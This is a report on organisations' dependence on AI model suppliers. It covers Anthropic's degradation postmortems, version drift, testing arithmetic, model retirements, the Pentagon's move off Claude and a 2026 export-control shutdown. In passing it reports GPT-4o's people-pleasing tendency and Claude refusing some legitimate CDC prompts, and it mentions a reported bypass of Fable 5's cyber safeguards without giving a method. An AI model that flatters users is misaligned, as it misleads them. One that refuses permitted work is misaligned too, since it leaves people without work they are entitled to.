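|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| A wrong setting on some servers caused errors as the model generated text | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September |
| A hidden bug in a compiler, which translates programs for the chips, upset the step that picks out the likeliest next words | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

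*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, describes how the first fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, rising to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one request misrouted. A fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each person sends many requests. If every request had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, someone who sent 40 of them would have about a one-in-three chance of being affected.

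Anthropic opened an incident only in early September, about a month after the first fault began. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits customers' detailed reports with helping to isolate the bugs. In a report quoted in Willison's blog post *Anthropic* (2025), the company explained that the delay arose because its evaluations had not picked up what users were complaining about and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them.

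Anthropic also runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. It has strict standards for keeping them equivalent, but each needs its own software, so the faults appeared at different rates on different platforms. Two customers using the same version could therefore have had quite different experiences, and pinning a version gave no protection. Many users suspected Anthropic of saving money by serving a weaker model when demand was high. The company denied ever doing this, and the faults it described are enough to explain the complaints, but customers could not check either account.

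OpenAI has had at least one incident with a similar name. On 27 October 2026 it opened *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which covered three parts of its API. In the first notice, OpenAI did not say whether the answers were worse or only slower.

### Changes to the product around the model

In April 2026, after a month of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published a second report. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. Customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

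On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It did so because high effort sometimes took so long that the screen seemed to have frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much less waiting, and a message in the product explained the change. Users found the tool less intelligent, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. The company reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic had misjudged the trade-off, and the episode suggests that notice alone does little for customers who never change the defaults.

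The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once after an hour's break, to make the conversation cheaper to resume. It deleted the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model went on editing files with less and less record of why it had started. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also forced the system to reprocess text it would normally have kept in temporary storage, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

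The faulty code had passed human review, automated review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then hid the bug from Anthropic's staff, who were often using a different build from the one customers had. The company took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

The last change shows that a small edit to a system prompt can reduce a model's performance. Claude Opus 4.7 was more verbose than Opus 4.6, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Weeks of internal testing found nothing wrong. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the limit had lowered both models' scores by 3%. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April, four days after launch.

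Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Many customers were angry that Anthropic had taken so long to agree with them. The company had started investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It now plans to test every change to the system prompt on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version.

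An institution that buys a finished product is exposed to more of the supplier's changes than one that calls a model through the API and writes its own instructions, but it has less to maintain.

### What happens to a workflow when the version changes

Researchers were measuring changes between versions well before these incidents. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first edition of the study, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

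Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the study had measured a change in behaviour and not a loss of ability. All the numbers in the first test were prime, so a model that had switched from habitually answering "prime" to "not prime" would appear to have lost its ability. The June version had also begun to wrap its programs in extra formatting, which stopped them from running as written. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text in a later edition of the study, the June programs passed more often than the March ones.

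The reply is right about the model's ability, but a customer's software may depend on its behaviour. A company that fed GPT-4's programs straight into another system in June 2023 would have seen most of them fail, even though the model could write better code than before. The problem was easy to fix once someone found the cause. As with the M16's gunpowder, the earlier results applied to only one configuration.

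Later work has moved from benchmarks to working software. Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe an enterprise search product that went through successive GPT upgrades. The old prompts no longer gave consistent results on the new models, so the developers had to redesign them and build a set of tests to restore the product's behaviour. One product, described by people who work on it, cannot show how often upgrades cause trouble or how large the typical shift is.

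In 2026, Anthropic's engineers began adjusting Claude Code a few weeks before they released Opus 4.7, because each model responds slightly differently to the same instructions. Anthropic still lost 3% on one test, so a customer with fewer staff should not expect old prompts to work unchanged with a new model. One thread on OpenAI's developer forum is a complaint that a speech model had become worse in languages other than English, and in another a customer asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until it has a "genuine behavioral replacement". People rarely post about upgrades that went smoothly, so the forum doesn't show how common these problems are.

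### How many test cases it takes to notice a fall

Suppose the claims office from the first section sorts incoming forms with a model that gets 95% of them right. Before moving to a new version, the office wants to know whether accuracy would fall to 92%, which at 1,000 forms a day would mean 30 more mistakes. It takes past forms whose correct category its staff have agreed on, runs them through the new version, and counts the errors.

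A small test will not settle the matter. On 100 forms, the old version might make five mistakes and the new one eight, but luck could easily produce that difference between two equally good versions. If the office gives each version its own random sample of forms, the number it needs for each is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions will look different in one test in 20. The figure 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ four times out of five. With accuracies of 0.95 and 0.92, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,060 forms per version.

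The office needs fewer forms if both versions sort the same ones, because the comparison then depends only on forms that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Let *b* be the share that only the old version gets right and *c* the share that only the new one gets right. The expression in square brackets then becomes *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)². If *b* is 4% and *c* is 1%, accuracy still falls by three points, but the office needs only about 430 forms. If the versions disagree more often, with *b* at 5% and *c* at 2%, it needs about 600.

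Overall accuracy can also hide a serious fault. If 3% of forms are flood claims, a new version could missort all of them and lower overall accuracy by no more than three points. The office would do better to test flood claims separately, where a few dozen forms would be enough to reveal a failure that large. It should also expect two or three false alarms a year if it runs a test at the 5% level every week, even if the model never changes.

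The same arithmetic helps explain why the 2025 server faults were so hard to detect. Anthropic did not publish how much the faults reduced quality, so this example assumes that a misdirected request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a good answer. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, average accuracy would have fallen by about three points, which a test with roughly 940 cases in each sample could detect. In early August, when 0.8% were affected, accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 points, and a test would have needed about 300,000 cases in each sample to detect it. No customer runs a test that large, so customers' complaints would be the main way to discover a fault that small.

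### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some people had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) also says that some subscribers needed more time to move work, such as generating creative ideas, off the model. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, giving 15 days' notice. By then 0.1% of users chose it on any given day, which, given ChatGPT's size, could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

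Business, enterprise and education customers had slightly longer, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. They kept GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are copies of ChatGPT that a customer has set up with its own instructions and documents. OpenAI then automatically moved custom GPTs to the closest newer model, whether or not their owners had tested it. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets large customers restore some older models for a limited period.

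OpenAI retires models more slowly from its API than from ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after the date in its API name, but developers can use it until 1 April 2027. The table lists the lifetimes of several versions on OpenAI's schedule of November 2026, counted from the dates in their names.

| Version | Last day in the API | Approximate lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
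| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| o3-2025-04-16 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months | 6 months |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17 | 1 April 2027 | 12 months | 6 months |
| gpt-image-2-2026-04-21 | 10 February 2027 | 10 months | 3 months |

The schedule makes newer versions look shorter-lived than they are, because it lists only versions that OpenAI has already decided to close. Recent models that will last longer are not on it yet. The notice periods are firmer evidence. An office that needs three months to test and adjust to a replacement would use up all the notice that GPT-4o customers received and overrun Anthropic's 60-day minimum.

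Even shutdown dates can be hard to establish. The customer who asked OpenAI about gpt-5-mini had received a notice giving the date as 10 December, a day earlier than the schedule. Patel (2026), in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, asked whether the ChatGPT retirements also applied on Microsoft's cloud, and needed an answer "before my prod [live system] goes down".

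After a model is retired, an office can compare it with its replacement only by using answers it saved earlier. In October 2026 someone on OpenAI's forum was looking for archived outputs from a version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's testing service was also due to close on 30 November 2026, so customers who had built their regression tests there had to move them.

### The case for moving to the new version

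Pinning an old version has drawbacks that grow with time. New versions are usually better overall, so most people switch without complaint. Anthropic retested its automatic reviewer on the faulty code that had made Claude Code forgetful. Given enough surrounding material, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, so an office that had pinned its reviewer to Opus 4.6 for stability would have missed it. A pinned model's knowledge also stops at its training date, so it won't cover later laws or products unless the office supplies the information.

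An old version may also lack safety improvements made since its release. VentureBeat reported that some people thought GPT-4o was unsafe to keep at all because of its tendency to please users. The report came when OpenAI gave about three months' notice that it would remove one version from the API in February 2026. On this view, the protest that brought the model back was partly a result of that tendency. A supplier can add filters around an old model, but a habit learned in training is harder to remove without producing a new version.

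OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running for one customer after its shutdown date. Buying it is better evidence of how much a customer values stability than asking OpenAI to keep the model available to everyone. Few small offices could afford it, so the notice period in their contract matters more to them.

For most tasks the new version is probably the better choice, provided the office has checked it on its own work. The argument for pinning the old version is strongest where a small change in behaviour would be harmful and hard to notice, as in a system that passes a model's output directly to other software. Even there, pinning mostly gives the office time to test the new version.

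## The Pentagon's move away from Claude in 2026

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set out to stop using all Anthropic models. The department relied on Anthropic's Claude for classified work and was still replacing it more than six months later. When a supplier retires a model version, by contrast, most customers move to the same company's next one.

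### How Claude reached classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that it was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. Anthropic made it available on those networks by working with Palantir, a data-analysis software company, and Amazon's cloud business.

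Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed. In June 2025 officials cleared Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data. A month later the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

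From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security work. The commercial version of Claude did not suit all government work. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic and its partners then had to arrange suitable access.

The military's models were also more stable than an ordinary customer's. Once Anthropic had handed a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not alter the model, shut it down or see what users typed. Each new version had to replace the old one entirely, and the cloud companies and the Pentagon tested it before anyone used it in operations. Anthropic therefore could not have updated a model silently, the way OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025.

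### A model inside another company's product

The best-known military product containing Claude was Palantir's Maven Smart System. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) trace it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to adopt AI faster for finding targets and producing other battlefield intelligence. Google, the main industry partner, withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir soon took over the contract.

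The Maven Smart System gathers data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and helps commanders turn it into targeting recommendations. American forces have used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Its tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

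Under this arrangement, the military relied on Palantir for the platform and its data tools, and on Anthropic for a model inside the platform. It could replace Claude and still depend on Palantir just as much. Google's departure had already shown that a Maven supplier could leave for reasons unrelated to how well its technology worked.

### The two limits

Anthropic's terms for defence customers were looser than its public ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

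In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new platform for generative AI on unclassified networks. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave.

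The first argument is a judgement about public policy, and better models would make it more pressing. The second is a manufacturer's warning about its product, and it would weaken if better models passed suitable tests.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in lawful operations. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later testified that Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander could hardly plan an operation around such a call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a critical supplier creates uncertainty in operations if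 it keeps control over lawful uses.

Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. He wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

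### The order to leave

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive defence systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused on 26 February, having repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

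The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

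Many civilian agencies acted within a week. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it was finding out what depended on Claude after the decision to remove it. The speed of these cuts suggests that most of the agencies did not depend much on Claude, although nobody has published what work they lost.

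Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic continued despite announcements that implied a clean break. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. News reports soon said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it.

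### Replacing it

Contractors had trouble first. Several trade associations told the court that the orders had frozen partnerships and "thrown into disarray" their members' workflows. Some members sold the government products that contained work produced with Claude, and they did not know whether the ban covered that work. Others faced re-engineering their products to keep their Pentagon contracts. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. These accounts come from businesses that opposed the ban, but the partner's switch is a concrete effect.

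Military users told Reuters in March that dropping Claude was not easy, while other suppliers hurried to replace it. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes generals calling start-ups such as Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. Second Front, which helps technology companies meet the requirements of secure Pentagon networks, reported a "massive increase in demand". Besides building a model, a supplier had to get permission to run it on those networks.

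The Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude in early June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined GenAI.mil by the end of August. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off Claude, that Maven and the other Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

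By then both deadlines had passed. On 26 March, Judge Lin of the district court in San Francisco had blocked some of the orders but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. Her ruling may have reduced the pressure. Michael did not explain what the 90% measured. It could refer to users, contracts or separate uses of the model, and the remaining 10% might be the hardest to move.

His account of Maven is also difficult to check. If models were still in testing in June and Maven had moved months before 10 September, Palantir either switched early in the summer or did so while tests continued for other systems. On 26 October Toh and Mullins wrote that it was "far from clear" that the military had ended its dependence on Anthropic's technology. They cite the BBC on the military's wider use of OpenAI's models, but for the difficulty of removing Claude they cite March reports by Fortune and Reuters.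 Those reports are good evidence that the move was hard at the start, but they can't show whether Michael was wrong about Maven in September.

The Pentagon could settle the question by publishing a count of the systems that still contain Claude and defining what it counts. Full disclosure is unlikely because some of the systems are classified, but a total would reveal little about any one of them.

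### Whether the replacements work as well

Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven users who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT liked them much better than Claude, and found Grok much faster than both. But Michael had pressed for the change and was reporting other people's opinions. The users were also probably comparing the newer ChatGPT with a version of Claude from before the dispute, which favoured ChatGPT. Even if they were right, faster or more pleasant answers are not necessarily more accurate.

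An unnamed official was less positive. The official paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil for having no API, being unable to build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) and not working inside email. These complaints were about the platform, and would probably have been the same if it had included Claude. Another official refused to see any work that staff had not run through AI at least once. This builds skill quickly, but it also makes staff reliant on whichever model is available.

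No public measurement compares the Pentagon's work before and after the switch. The Pentagon could have made this comparison during the six-month overlap by giving the same prompts to Claude and its replacements. Its evaluators already tested each new Claude model on prompts that imitated real work, and compared the results with earlier models and with people's answers. As in the claims office example, detecting a three-point fall in accuracy would have taken at least several hundred cases, which is feasible for a department of that size. If the Pentagon did run such a test, the results are probably classified.

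### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. The cases went in opposite directions.

| | Law of 2010 (section 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
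| First decision | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main decision | 27 August: set the designation aside | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government's appeal against the first decision, on hold in August | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, filed on 13 October |

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. In the Pentagon's four pages of reasons, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The judge stressed that the Pentagon could choose any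 supplier but could not impose penalties this broad.

The appeals court considered the broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion, explains that the majority did not require a bad motive. It was enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude to behave could deny the Pentagon some uses. Anthropic argued that it could not alter a deployed model, but the judges replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

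The two courts were partly judging different things. Judge Lin's findings concern a model already in place, which cannot change, while the majority was considering the next version. The majority is right that a customer that approves one version still depends on how its supplier trains the next. The refusals at the public health agency also show that a model's training can obstruct legitimate work. But the majority's argument applies to every supplier that trains its own models, including the replacements. The Pentagon's tests before each deployment give some protection, though they could miss a rare refusal. A contract for all lawful uses would not remove that risk either, because training can cause refusals by accident.

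Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In October, seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument in a brief supporting a rehearing. The evidence for this concern is mixed so far, since other suppliers have signed agreements with the Pentagon, but a company that wants the contract has little reason to complain in public.

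The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the appeals case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. Anthropic went into December with one designation set aside and the other still in force. Contractors that remove Claude now spend money on a change that a rehearing could make unnecessary.

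### What made leaving slow

Four things tied the Pentagon to Claude, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Approval is the best documented explanation. Anthropic's vetting had taken 18 months, and any rival new to classified networks needed its own clearances and tests. The demand for Second Front's services fits this. The Pentagon evidently shortened the process, since several rivals' models reached classified systems within months. No public account describes which checks it shortened or dropped.

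Integration was the second. Contractors had connected Claude to their own software, and the previous section showed that prompts written for one model can fail on the next. Moving to another company's model should be at least as disruptive. Maven may have made the change easier, because Palantir could replace the model once for everyone who used the platform, whereas offices with their own connections to Claude would each have had to do that work. Using an intermediary may therefore make it easier to change models but harder to leave the intermediary.

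The third was that the Pentagon did not know everywhere Claude was used. The appeals court accepted that the department could make a "clean break" through a broad ban, because checking each contractor's uses one by one would bring delay, expense and uncertainty. This suggests that the department had no complete list of where Claude was used. An institution cannot plan a replacement for a component it doesn't know it has, and a model inside a contractor's product is easy to miss.

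User habits are the fourth, and the evidence for them is the weakest. Military users complained in March, but six months later Michael described people who preferred the new models. If that is accurate, habits changed fairly quickly. However, users may feel comfortable with a new model well before they learn where it tends to be wrong, which takes longer than learning to use it.

### Michael's own conclusion

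Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. He said the leading model changes every month or so, and a department tied to one that had fallen behind would give its forces a worse tool.

The events of February give a stronger reason than the one he offered. A customer with no alternative can accept a supplier's terms, force it to change them or do without. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, but the six-month phase-out, and the president's threat of criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during it, indicate that no other vendor was ready. If the Pentagon had already approved a second model and tested it on the same tasks, it could have let the contract lapse. It might still have punished Anthropic, since Judge Lin found that the motive was retaliation, but it would not have needed a company it called a threat to keep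 providing service for six more months.

The new arrangement is an incomplete remedy by Michael's own standard. If the aim is to have whichever model leads, excluding one of the leading developers works against it. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above Google's newest model, but the Pentagon's designation keeps it out of the arrangement. That disadvantage may be acceptable to a department that will not accept the two limits.

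An approved model is also not a usable fallback until someone has tested it on the task in question and trained people to use it. Approving several models does not reduce the dependence on Palantir either. Toh and Mullins argue that the government should rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee parts of its AI systems, especially the data that models draw on, while continuing to buy commercial technology. They concede that this would be inefficient and expensive at first. But it would address the dependence on Palantir's platform, which the Pentagon's move away from Claude left unchanged. If Palantir and the Pentagon fell out as Anthropic and the Pentagon did, the military would have to replace the platform as well as the models inside it.

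## The June 2026 order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon chose to stop using Claude and took months to do it. On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, by contrast, every customer of Anthropic's two newest models lost access within hours because the US Commerce Department had sent the company a letter.

Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix security flaws. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

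| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both models, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifted its controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned to users worldwide |

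Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. When Anthropic retires a publicly released model, it gives customers at least 60 days' notice.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 full days. On 1 July Anthropic restored it on the platforms it runs itself, and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Anthropic had also added a stricter filter, which it admitted would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. As at the launch, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered blocked requests, so users would now get the older model's answers more often. A team that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to test it again.

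The German broadcaster DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on its future models. Lutnick said the Commerce Department could reimpose them if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

The Commerce Department runs US export controls on sensitive technology. It can privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular product now needs a licence. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. A Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026) describes threats of criminal and civil penalties.

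Blocking users outside the United States would not have satisfied the order. The law firm Steptoe explains that under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed to know each user's citizenship or residency status, which it could not reliably check in real time.

Business customers made the problem harder. A U.S. bank may use one account for hundreds of employees, some of them on work visas, and its software may call the model with no person logged in. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that they might have to control who used the models through internal tools and autonomous agents as well as direct logins.

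A total shutdown was the safe way to comply at such short notice. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that it may also have served a political purpose, and it meant the order affected American customers too. A future order might spare them. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' nationality. If the company became able to sort users by nationality, foreign customers could lose a model while Americans kept it, and Washington would probably face less pressure to ease the order.

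### The dispute over the order

The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the problem grave. The government's position, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes it, was that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and the company refused. An administration official told the news site Axios (*Scoop*) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration.

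Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence, that the finding was minor and that rival models could do the same things. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It had let officials test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this early cooperation did not protect the company or its customers from the order.

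Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that other departments had not formally reviewed it because the rules did not require it. He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, assesses models. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's judgement, and it does not show what officials knew on 12 June. But it makes the emergency harder to understand, and the department has not published an assessment that explains it.

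Many observers saw the order as more punishment for a company already fighting the Pentagon over being labeled a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found no clear reason why the department had singled out Anthropic. Within two weeks, however, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit a new model, which suggests officials were worried about the technology as well as the company. Anthropic had contributed to that worry by describing an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. One cybersecurity researcher quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, argued that the government had simply taken the company at its word.

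### Whether using a model is an export

No government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, and lawyers doubted that the rules allowed it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology to a foreign person. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives its answers but not its parameters. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing controls did not cover it.

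The government's best reply is that access to a model can transfer some of its technology through distillation, in which a developer sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The Review responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, it argues, answering questions should not count as a release just because the answers can be used for distillation.

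Rozenshtein raises another theory, that particular answers could be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention answers. It also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to foreign nationals from every country.

The objections look strong, but no judge ruled on them. The one customer known to have sued dropped its case once access returned. Kessler told the committee that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. An institution planning for next year should therefore assume that the government could cut off access again, and that a court would probably not restore it in time.

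### What customers lost

The customer that sued was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada. In a complaint filed on 23 June, it asked the court to set aside the order and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's claim that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform".

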